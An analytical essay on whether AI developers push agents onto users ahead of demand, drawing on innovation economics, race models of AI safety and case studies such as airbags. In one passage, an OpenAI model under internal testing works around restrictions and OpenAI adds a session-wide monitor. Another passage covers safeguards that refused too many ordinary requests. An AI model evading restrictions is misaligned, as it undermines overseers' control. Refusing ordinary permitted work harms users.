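# When AI developers release agents before users ask for them: effects on testing, consent, feedback and regulation

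## Technology push and demand pull: what the terms mean and how to tell them apart

Innovation means bringing something new to market. Since the 1960s, economists have disagreed about whether it starts with technical progress, which gives suppliers new things to sell, or with what buyers want, which suppliers then try to make. *An Overview of Innovation* (Kline and Rosenberg, 1986) gives an example of each. Thomas Edison's first invention started with the technology. He built a machine that could tally votes in the US Congress almost instantly, and several congressmen told him it was the last thing they wanted. Synthetic rubber became an industry because of demand. Chemists had completed most of the basic science before the First World War, but there was no market for the substitute while natural rubber was cheap. That changed when the Second World War cut the supply of natural rubber and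 its price rose.

Technology push is innovation that starts from what suppliers can build, before buyers have shown they want it. Demand pull starts from a want buyers have already shown by asking, paying, or improvising their own solutions. Latent demand falls between the two, because people do not express the want until a product exists to satisfy it. Suppliers of pushed products usually say that latent demand exists, and sometimes it does, but nobody can observe it before the release.

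The distinction matters for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over several steps, such as browsing, buying or running code, with limited supervision. An agent may send an email that a chatbot would only draft. A developer can add an agent to software that millions of people already have without waiting for any of them to ask, and people disagree about whether releasing agents this way makes them less safe.

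### The linear model and Schmookler's patents

For decades after the Second World War, most discussion of innovation relied on what critics call the linear model, in which research leads to development, then production, then marketing. This is the plainest form of technology push, because buyers appear only at the end and nothing they do affects the earlier steps.

The American economist Jacob Schmookler argued the opposite, most fully in a 1966 book. He assumed that the ability to invent is widespread and follows profit. A larger market should then attract more invention, partly because inventions for it pay better and partly because more people run into its problems. To test this, he counted US patents for capital goods (the machinery and equipment that firms use in production) by the industry that would use each invention. He then compared each industry's count with its investment.

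Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, reports that across up to 23 industries, for periods between 1936 and 1950, differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the variation in patents on inventions meant for each industry's use. An industry that invested twice as much had roughly twice as many. When Schmookler sorted patents by the industry that produced them, the link with sales was only about half as strong. He explained that firms in fields with a rich stock of knowledge, such as chemicals and electronics, made inventions for other industries. Even the best-known case for demand pull therefore left room for technology push, because demand influenced which industries the inventions were for, while technical knowledge influenced which industries produced them.

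Schmookler's sample leaned towards older industries such as timber and clothing. Scherer repeated the analysis with patents that 443 large US corporations received in 1976 and 1977, covering 245 manufacturing industries. Investment accounted for about 54 per cent of the variation in capital goods patents, while comparable measures of demand accounted for only 15 to 20 per cent of the variation in industrial materials patents. *Innovation Driving Industrial Dynamics* (Cantner and Guerzoni, 2009), a review of the debate, describes this as a rejection of demand pull for manufacturing in general. Scherer's own reading was milder, since every relationship he tested was positive and statistically significant, though weaker than Schmookler's.

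In the retest, Scherer compared the patents with investment in 1972, 1973 and 1974, and found the strongest link for 1974. Allowing for the time that filing and examination take, the inventors also did their work around 1974, although an invention prompted by demand should come after that demand. Scherer thought this might be chance, or might mean that corporate inventors anticipate demand. If they do, some of what looks like demand pull in the statistics began with suppliers guessing what buyers would want.

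### Need is not demand

Other researchers studied individual innovations. The best-known survey, by Myers and Marquis in 1969, covered 567 innovations in five industries and found demand factors prominent in about three-quarters of them. Several similar studies followed, and for about a decade many scholars accepted that technology follows demand.

Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reexamined these studies and found many of the conclusions invalid. The studies defined "demand factors" so broadly that the term included influences that had little to do with demand in the economic sense. They also addressed different questions about different kinds of innovation, so their results did not support a single conclusion.

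Mowery and Rosenberg also objected to how researchers had picked their cases. If a researcher collects products that succeeded and asks whether each met a want, the answer will nearly always be yes, because people bought them. The sample leaves out failures such as the vote-counting machine. Such a study cannot explain why one product appeared and another did not, or why a product appeared when it did. Dosi (1982) similarly complained in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* that these researchers could not separate demand from the "limitless set of human needs".

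A need here is anything people would be glad to have. Demand is how much of it they will buy at a given price, with the alternatives available. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, shows how much the two can differ. Nearly every passenger would like a shorter flight, and Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about half the time of a Boeing 747. But Kline and Rosenberg put its fuel cost per passenger mile at at least 15 times the 747's, and few people would pay several hundred dollars extra to save a few hours.

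The same confusion can easily arise with agents. Almost everyone would like help with dull errands, but a developer cannot infer from that need how many people would hand over their passwords and a payment card, or what error rate they would accept. Claims of latent demand deserve the same caution. Sales can refute such a claim if the supplier states before release who will buy and at what price. A supplier who waits for a success and then says that people had wanted the product all along repeats the mistake that Mowery and Rosenberg found.

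The paper treats both supply and demand as crucial and criticises the habit of looking at only one.

### Why most scholars now treat push and pull as interacting

Dosi argued that demand-pull theories treat technical progress as a choice among existing technologies without explaining where those technologies come from, while technology-push theories explain their origin but ignore economic factors. He proposed that engineers work within a "technological paradigm", a shared idea of which problems matter and what a solution looks like. Technical and economic forces together produce the paradigm, which then sets the path that most progress follows. On this view, buyers can influence the next model of a product fairly easily, but they have much less influence over which kinds of product engineers think of making.

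Kline and Rosenberg went further and rejected the linear model. Their "chain-linked" alternative begins with a design. Detailed design and testing, production and marketing follow, and information flows back from every stage to earlier ones. Users' experience of one version informs the design of the next. Science sits alongside the chain. Designers first use what they already know, then ask colleagues and consult the literature, and commission research only when that fails. Kline and Rosenberg point out that people invented and improved the bicycle without an adequate theory of why it stays upright.

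In such a loop, it soon stops making sense to ask whether push or pull came first, and Kline and Rosenberg call the argument "artificial". Each market need leads in time to a new design, and each successful design changes the market. Cars show how a product that begins as push in one industry can create pull in others. Before cars existed, people used petroleum mainly for lighting. The spread of cars created an enormous demand for fuel, which led the oil industry to develop new refining methods. Cars had a similar effect on the glass, rubber and steel industries.

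Later work on the demand side was more exact about whose wants count. Cantner and Guerzoni trace a line of research on "lead users", the economist Eric von Hippel's term for people who already face problems that the rest of the market will meet later. Lead users can say precisely what they need, and some build it themselves. Most other customers can tell a supplier little about what they need. The same product may therefore be pull for some people and push for others. For example, a programmer who had already rigged up a chatbot to run commands had shown a want for an agent, while an office worker who finds what may be identical software in a spreadsheet program one morning had not.

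*Technology push and demand pull perspectives in innovation studies* (Di Stefano, Gambardella and Verona, 2012) analyses the most influential articles on the topic, statistically grouping works by how often later authors cite them together. In this literature, demand has a more precise role as one source of innovation, and firms' own competences have a large role because they let firms match a technology to a market. According to *Pushes and Pulls* (Godin and Lane, 2013), demand pull emerged in the 1960s, was developed into formal models in the 1970s and 1980s, and was then absorbed into models with many factors.

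Both forces matter, but not necessarily equally. Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, followed 307 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012 through their purchases from one another and their patent citations. Innovation by suppliers drove growth and further innovation in the industries they supplied. The data did not support an effect of customers' demand on suppliers' innovation. This result is about whole industries, and individual products can still begin with a customer's request, but it makes it harder to assume that whatever suppliers built was a response to demand.

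M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tried to forecast technical advances in electronic components. Forecasts based on past advances did not improve when they added information about the range of products on sale and the competition between manufacturers. They had no data on prices, sales volumes or what buyers valued, so their indicators may have missed some effects of demand.

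### Performance oversupply

A product can also start by meeting a real want and then exceed it. *Performance Provided, Market Demand, and the Product Life Cycle*, a chapter of Clayton Christensen's 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*, describes industries in which technologists improved products faster than the market needed or could absorb. Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor, called this performance oversupply.

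This happens when a product improves faster than the performance its customers can use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the product improves by 30 per cent a year while the performance they can use grows by 10 per cent. If the product starts at half the level they can use, it will exceed that level in a little over four years. After that, each improvement adds cost or complexity that they have no use for, and a simpler, cheaper rival has a chance to win them over. Christensen's example was word processing. In 1983 typists had to pause for the computer to catch up, but twenty years later processors were faster than most users could exploit.

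*How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, examines 77 cases that Christensen and Michael Raynor had used to illustrate their theory. The researchers surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each case. In 60 of the 77 cases (78 per cent), the experts did not think that established firms had exceeded what customers needed, or were likely to. One expert, asked about surgery, wondered what exceeding patients' needs would look like: "too little risk of death?" These are opinions, and some may be wrong, but Christensen and Raynor chose the cases, so any bias in the sample should have favoured their theory.

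The experts' main reason was that needs grow. When office networks became faster, customers found uses for the extra bandwidth. Apple used the processing power of the first Macintosh for a graphical display that made the machine easier for beginners. People may therefore rely on today's spare capability in five years, which is one way latent demand becomes ordinary demand.

Many buyers, however, seem content with less than the best. M'Hamdi and Jeong found that for a typical component capability, only about 1.5 per cent of the products on offer came near the technical frontier. The figure is based on catalogue entries rather than sales, so it is only suggestive.

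Hands-free driver assistance shows why push and pull can be hard to tell apart. These systems steer and brake while the driver, hands off the wheel, stays responsible. In the research firm J.D. Power's 2026 survey of car technology, owners rated them below basic driver assistance, which does less, according to CBT News' *Owners rate simple tech higher than advanced automation, JD Power finds* (2026). Hands-free systems also ranked among the most problematic features in the survey, so the lower ratings may come from owners who never wanted hands-free driving or from owners who wanted it and got a poor version.

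### Five signs of push, and how each can mislead

Outsiders seldom know why a company started work on a product, so they must infer push from five visible signs: nobody asked for the product, the supplier bundles it with others, it is on by default, far more people have it than use it, and few would pay for it separately.

The most obvious sign of technology push is that nobody asked for the product, but this is weak evidence. Few buyers are likely to have asked for a car that switches itself on. Yet smart ignition, which does this, ranked highest for overall satisfaction in the 2026 J.D. Power survey, with only 2.4 problems per 100 vehicles, as CarPro reports. Auto Remarketing's *JD Power 2026 U.S. Tech Experience Index reinforces consumer desire* (2026) reports that owners are happiest with technology they barely notice, and people rarely ask for things they would barely notice. Requests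 can also be weak evidence of demand pull. Kline and Rosenberg observed in 1986 that solar energy had many articulate supporters even though it cost about ten times too much for wide use in power generation.

Bundling means selling a feature only as part of a product people already buy, so the feature has no price or sales figure of its own. If a software company adds an agent to its office package and raises the subscription price, revenue goes up with every renewal, whether or not anyone opens the agent. A supplier that doubts a feature would sell has good reason to bundle it, but suppliers also bundle features that everyone wants, such as headlights on cars. So neither the decision to bundle a feature nor the revenue from the bundle shows how much demand there is for it.

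A default-on feature is active for every user who does not find and change a setting. A supplier confident of demand could leave the feature off and let people switch it on, so turning it on by default suggests some doubt about how many would. But some features are valuable because users do not have to think about them. Smart climate control, for example, would be a poor product if the driver had to remember to start it. Most people leave defaults alone, but this does not show demand either, since they may like the feature or may never have found the setting.

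A gap between installation and use is better evidence because it reflects what people do. For example, some car makers now fit a screen in front of the passenger seat. CBT News says that most owners never use it, while Carscoops, a motoring news site, reports from the same 2026 survey that one in three owners never turned it on. The two accounts may rest on different questions, which matters because never trying a screen and trying it but then stopping call for different explanations. Low use is also normal for things people value as insurance, such as a spare tyre.

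High use can also overstate demand, because people use what they already have. J.D. Power (2025) surveyed 76,230 owners of new cars for the previous year's edition. Dealership Guy (2025) reports from it that 93 per cent of customers said they used their blind-spot camera most of the time, while 74 per cent wanted one in a future vehicle. If both shares describe the same owners, about one in five used the camera regularly without wanting it again.

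Willingness to pay separately is the strongest of the five signs because it comes closest to what economists mean by demand. It needs an actual price. In the 2025 survey, 62 per cent of owners said they would like to make payments from the car, but saying so cost them nothing. A refusal to pay, even at a real price, may reflect the alternatives available at the time. Manufacturers, for example, had no reason to buy synthetic rubber until natural rubber became scarce. Buyers also tend to undervalue features that mainly protect other people. A driver gains little from the filter on the car's exhaust, which mainly benefits bystanders, the people or organisations that a system affects although they neither bought nor used it.

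The signs are most convincing when they appear together and persist. A new product with latent demand may show all five in its first months, because people have not yet discovered what it is for. If, two years later, the supplier still has to bundle it, most owners still ignore it, and hardly anyone would pay for it, latent demand is no longer a likely explanation.

### Where a product starts and whether it is safe

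Push and pull describe where a product starts, not whether it is good or safe. People ask for cigarettes and keep buying them, yet smoking kills a large share of smokers. Edison's vote counter was pure push and harmed nobody. Concorde failed because too few people would pay for what it did well, which has no bearing on how safely it flew.

Demand also doesn't measure a product's effects on people other than its buyers. An agent that thousands of customers requested can still send unwanted messages to people who are not customers, or place orders that a small shop then has to cancel. But a developer that releases a product nobody requested has not heard from users beforehand about what they want it for and what they would refuse to let it do.

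## The case that releasing ahead of demand moves risk onto the public

Critics of early release argue that it also moves risk onto the public. Customers who ask for a product, compare it with others and pay for it can turn down one that fails too often. People who find an agent inside software they already use get no such chance to refuse it, and neither do bystanders. The developer can therefore release an agent with more faults than paying buyers would have accepted, leaving the public to discover them.

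Some of these critics work in the industry. Matt Maher, who runs the technology research firm M7 Innovations, complained that large technology companies "bludgeon us with solutions that are desperately looking for problems" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*). Enzor-DeMeo, the chief executive of Mozilla, writes that "companies are forcing AI on users" (2026, *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*). Mozilla's Firefox browser has a switch that turns AI features off, so the company stands to gain if readers agree.

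AI safety researchers worry more about speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which concerns AI far more capable than people (artificial superintelligence, or ASI), warns, "Those prepared to throw safety out the window may get to ASI first."

### Why developers push

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). For the whole year they expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that this is nearly three times the level of two years ago and that investors want to know when the returns will begin. Most of the cost of a data centre falls due whether or not anyone uses it. These four companies also own some of the world's most widely used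 software, and adding an agent to it is quicker than persuading each user to buy one.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is less able to absorb losses. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times the figure of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). On those figures, it spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

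Its rival Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit in the same quarter, on revenue of $16.8 billion, so not every developer is pushing products to cover a loss. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet those commitments only if its revenue keeps growing quickly.

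Developers also fear losing users to each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development under certain conditions. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it no longer made sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". *The State of AI* reports that Coxon, a departing Anthropic employee, described the company's safety work as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

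Developers benefit from use even when the user pays nothing. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and by August it expected them to bring in $1 billion a year, according to Landymore. Use also produces data. When an agent books the wrong flight for a customer, the developer learns about a mistake its staff may never have thought to test for.

Investors also put pressure on developers to release on schedule. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic hopes to list its shares at $1.4 trillion. Neither valuation makes sense without years of rapid growth. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes how this pressure can affect a company. The safety team wants more testing, but the sales team has promised customers delivery, the company has reserved computing capacity, and the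 finance chief sees a shortfall for the quarter. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, recommends that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, because otherwise they may find that they can't afford to use their right to pause.

Anthropic has some legal protection against this pressure. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That duty allows directors to accept a missed target for the sake of safety, but it does not specify when they should.

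### How bundling removes the buyer's check

A business considering an agent to handle refunds can run a trial, count the errors, negotiate a contract or decide not to buy. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that unreliability does deter such buyers. They point out that organisations often care less about whether an agent can do a task than whether it does it correctly every time.

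This pressure can reach the developer through the price. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. The AI lowers the agencies' costs, but they pay for its accidents, such as bad legal advice to a customer about a cancellation. Both the provider and the agencies can spend money to make accidents rarer.

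An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. Tsoy finds that this competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. In the basic version of the model, the provider bears none of the accident costs, but it can charge more for a safer product, which gives it a reason to invest in safety. It may invest too little, because the agencies keep part of the gain through bargaining. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

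Bundling breaks the link between an agent's quality and what the developer earns from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user pays $20 a month for an office package worth $40 to her. The developer adds an agent and raises the price to $23, and the agent's mistakes waste $10 worth of her time each month. She would refuse the agent if it were sold separately for $3, but she keeps paying for the package because she is still $7 a month better off than if she cancelled. The developer collects the extra $3 without losing a sale, which might have led it to notice the mistakes. If she finds a way to turn the agent off, she avoids the $10 loss, but the developer still gets the $3.

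A default-on setting makes the signal weaker still, because users who never chose the agent may not realise that it caused a problem.

The argument holds even if developers are careful. A developer has limited time and money and tends to spend them where it would otherwise lose revenue. If it would lose few sales over faults in a bundled agent but would lose users by releasing late, it has a reason to release early and fix the faults afterwards.

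### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known mathematical account of how competition can reduce safety. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

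Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 1.5 for team A and 1.2 for team B, and enmity is 0.5. If A is fairly careful and chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. B can beat that by setting its own safety just below 0.5. It would then succeed almost half the time, which is worth nearly 0.5 to it. Letting A win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so B cuts its precautions.

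A can foresee this, so it lowers its safety to 0.6, which raises its score to 0.9. B can now win only by lowering its own safety below 0.3. Winning that way is worth less than 0.3 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so B gains nothing by cutting further. A wins, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If B had not been in the race, A could have taken every precaution and still won.

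When capabilities are public, the winner's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so A's safety level is 0.6. If B improves to 1.4, the lead shrinks to 0.1, A's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.3 instead, A can choose maximum safety.

More competitors make a close race more likely. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2 and enmity stays at 0.5, the paper's formula puts the average chance of disaster at about 23 per cent with two teams and 45 per cent with five.

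Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With the same numbers and two teams, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, about 19 per cent if each knows only its own, and 23 per cent if both know both. This would count against early release, since a public product lets rivals measure how far ahead its maker is. But the result depends on the model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes newer work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to hold back, and a high enough risk of disaster stops them racing altogether.

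In the model, teams compete in a single race for a single prize. Safety work always slows teams down, at the same rate for each, and no team can repair a mistake. But a developer of commercial agents can still earn a good profit if it comes second, and it can correct many faults with an update. Most failures are also far smaller than the disaster in the model, so its percentages are not suitable as estimates for agents on sale today.

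The model also leaves out customers. Its teams never sell anything, so no buyer can reject an unsafe product or pay more for a safe one. This is a serious omission if the model is meant to describe an ordinary market. It matters less for the critics' argument, because they say that bundling and defaults create roughly this situation, in which developers watch each other closely and users have little say.

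Racing can also reduce safety even if no one chooses to take fewer precautions. Researchers study how to make AI systems safe by working with current ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers replace each system twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to work with it.

Competition does not force developers to release every product, however. In August 2026 Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public one, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A developer that already leads can hold back a model more easily. This fits the race model, in which a larger lead lets the leader put more into safety.

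### Who finds the faults

When a developer shortens testing, the remaining faults appear in use, and the people they affect may have had little choice about the risk. Passengers on Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, did not choose the flight-control software that contributed to two fatal crashes. An agent's user can at least complain to the developer, but someone who receives a message that the agent should not have sent may not know that an agent sent it.

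The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a market failure, meaning that the price of developing a product doesn't reflect the harm it does to other people. Its example is AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, which harms victims who have no part in the sale.

Responsibility is harder to trace when agents deal with other agents. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between the agents of different organisations, beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls. A shop could test its own agent thoroughly and still be harmed by how a customer's agent responds to it.

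### Whether paying customers demand safety

The argument's weakest premise is that customers who choose and pay for agents would insist on safety if they had the chance. Recent evidence from businesses that buy AI gives this premise mixed support at best.

In September 2026 Anthropic released new versions of its leading models after customers complained that earlier versions refused too many requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic said its safeguards would intervene 85 per cent less often on medical and biology questions, and about 60 per cent less often per session on cybersecurity for some users. It also introduced a way to monitor business use without storing customers' data, although it had at first required storage. These customers wanted fewer interruptions, and they had leverage to ask for them that users of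 a bundled agent lack.

People can ask for fewer safety interventions without asking for less safety. A safeguard that blocks a doctor's ordinary question is faulty, and a developer can remove such false alarms without allowing dangerous requests more often. But a fall in the number of interventions does not show whether the developer removed only false alarms or also let more of the dangerous requests through.

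The US government is a clearer example of a buyer that wanted fewer limits. It wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

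In Tsoy's model, travel agencies invest in safety because they pay for the accidents, which may explain why buyers press for some kinds of safety and not others. If the harm fell on strangers and no court or regulator made the agencies pay for it, they would lose that reason to invest. The premise is therefore much more plausible for reliability than for harm to bystanders. A bundled agent may well lose more files and place more wrong orders than one that had to sell on its own. But while a hospital has good reason to reject an agent that loses patients' records, it has little reason to pay extra for one that also refuses to help a stranger write malware.

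## The case that early release makes systems safer and lets demand form

Supporters of early release reply that the best time to find and fix mistakes is while a system is still too weak to do much damage. A developer that waited for people to ask for agents before releasing them would eventually release stronger agents, with faults nobody had seen. It might also wait forever, since people rarely ask for something they can't picture.

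### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing successive versions to the public to learn from their use and correct them. It explained its reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT. The document concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so nobody could plan a safe system purely in advance. It said that releasing less powerful versions would help developers avoid having only "one shot to get it right", give governments time to regulate, and let people "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low".

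OpenAI said it would change its plans significantly if the downsides of release, including speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits.

OpenAI's wording became more confident in March 2025. *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. On that view, developers should practise for the leap by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did when it at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. The company now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. On that assumption, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the new wording favoured releasing a model unless the company had incontrovertible evidence of immediate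 danger (Fortune, 2025).

In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called iterative deployment one of the company's best decisions and said it had become the industry standard (OpenAI, *Ten years*, 2025). He was more guarded four months later in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), adding that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy because the company also has to make the systems themselves safe. In 2025 the company had used GPT-2 as an example of the older, more cautious approach. Altman now says the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced but led OpenAI to iterative deployment.

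The latest full account, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), is narrower. It describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model sometimes worked around restrictions where earlier models had stopped, which OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and concluded that developers should combine testing with "limited, monitored deployment" and the ability to pause or roll back.

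This is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. But the first users were OpenAI's own staff, and the company could cut off their access immediately. The episode supports early release to a small group, which is very different from turning on an agent for everyone who has an office software package.

For the most powerful systems, OpenAI now wants evidence of safety before release. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) said that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. A year later, its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable such systems may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

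### Learning by using

The idea that use reveals faults is older than AI agents. The economist Nathan Rosenberg called it learning by using. In *Inside the Black Box* (Rosenberg, 1982), he observed that some faults become apparent only after extensive use. One example is metal fatigue in aircraft, because the metal weakens over many flights and a new aircraft shows no sign of it.

Complexity can also hide faults. When Bell Laboratories designed electronic telephone exchanges, its engineers underestimated how hard it would be to program the exchanges to respond correctly in every situation callers might create. The engineers could remove the remaining errors only by connecting the exchanges to real traffic.

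*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) examines two machines that a computer manufacturer had developed for its own factories. One inspected the dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the boards. By the time of the study, users had run into 27 faults serious enough to repair, and 22 of these had surprised both users and developers.

The machine that placed components, for example, found its position with a camera. It worked in the laboratory, where the developers tested it on green sample boards from the factory. In the factory it sometimes failed, because some boards were light yellow. The factory staff knew that the colour varied but did not know that it mattered. In another case, the developers had used adhesive tape instead of solder paste to avoid the cost of complying with rules on hazardous materials. Real paste formed small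 mounds, and components slid off them.

Better preparation might have prevented some of these surprises. For 15 of the 22, the necessary information existed when the engineers designed the machine, and in 10 of those cases they already had it. But a circuit board has many properties, and its colour became important only when the engineers chose a particular camera and lighting. To anticipate such problems, they would have had to check an enormous number of combinations.

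The other seven surprises came from changes that people made after the machines were in place. In five cases, users had worked with a machine for a while and wanted it to do something different. In the other two, engineers had altered another part of the production line. Laboratory tests could not have covered changes that nobody had yet thought of making. Testing agents before release has the same limit, because website owners redesign the sites that agents use, and users keep finding new tasks for agents.

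Rosenberg's book also includes a warning against releasing too widely, from the economist William Hughes. He was writing about large power stations, whose problems may not appear until they have run for a few years. Building more copies of the same design doesn't reveal those problems any sooner. Hughes thought that, for a major advance, it was usually best to build between two and half a dozen pioneering units in the first two or three years. Agents probably need a larger early release, since a thousand users will try more different things than a handful would. But adding users won't quickly reveal a fault that takes a year to develop, such as staff gradually forgetting how to check an agent's work.

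### Why a weak system may be safer to release

Suppose laboratory tests will miss a fault that would cause $1 million of damage in today's weak agent and $100 million in a much stronger one released later (the numbers are invented). If the developer waits, the expected damage is $100 million. If it releases the weak agent, the fault causes $1 million of damage, but the developer can look for a repair. With an even chance that the repair will also work in the stronger agent, the expected total falls to $51 million. Early release leads to less expected damage whenever that chance is more than 1 per cent.

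People outside the company also learn which tasks to check, and employers can write rules for their staff. The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* restates the argument that society can prepare better for both the technical and the political problems if change is gradual and people have concrete AI systems to think about.

The calculation fails if the weak agent doesn't have the fault. OpenAI's earlier models were less persistent and tended to give up when they met a restriction, so even very wide use of them might not have revealed how the long-running model would behave. OpenAI admitted in its 2025 statement that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The calculation also assumes that early release doesn't change when the stronger agent arrives. If revenue from the weak agent speeds up development of the strong one, or the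 release prompts a competitor to move faster, people have less time to use what they have learned.

### ChatGPT and latent demand

Supporters also point to ChatGPT as a case of latent demand. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", meaning the company was still studying it. Few members of the public had asked for anything like it. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A survey in 2021 could hardly have predicted this, since most people would not have understood the question.

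People's use of ChatGPT in its early months is much better evidence of demand than use of a bundled agent would be. They had to visit a website and open an account, rather than having it switched on for them, and they came back. If OpenAI had waited for requests, it might have concluded that there was almost no market.

But ChatGPT is one success, and people remember it because it succeeded. Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, points out that innovating firms have historically failed at high rates. A developer who defends a new agent by citing only ChatGPT is open to Mowery and Rosenberg's objection to studying only successes. Demand for a chatbot is also different from demand for an agent that can spend money.

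### Airbags: a safety feature that few people bought

Carmakers have also pushed products whose only purpose was safety. In the early 1970s General Motors (GM) fitted airbags to 1,000 Chevrolets and placed them in high-mileage fleets. It then offered airbags to the public on large Oldsmobiles, Buicks and Cadillacs from the 1974 to 1976 model years. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* puts the price at between $181 and $300. GM could make 100,000 such cars a year but built only 10,321 in three years, about 3 per cent of capacity, and then gave up.

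GM acted partly because the government had warned carmakers in 1969 that it planned to require protection of this kind. The sales figures are also a poor measure of demand. The Wall Street Journal accused GM and its dealers of discouraging sales, although GM's large investment makes this hard to believe. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983), a study for the government, concluded that sellers would first have to calm buyers' fears and doubts, which made it easy for sellers to dismiss airbags as poor value.

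Demand for airbags did form later, partly because regulation made the alternative less attractive. Mercedes-Benz brought airbags back for the 1984 model year. That year the US government also required carmakers to phase in restraints that work without any action by the occupant, either airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves. Buyers found the automatic belts awkward and chose airbags, even at extra cost. Chrysler then made driver airbags standard in all its cars, and in 1991 Congress required airbags in all new passenger vehicles by 1998.

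The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, credits frontal airbags with saving more than 50,000 lives. Its *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) estimates that they saved 2,790 lives in 2017 alone. Many of those people would have died if GM and everyone else had taken GM's poor sales as proof that the public would never want airbags.

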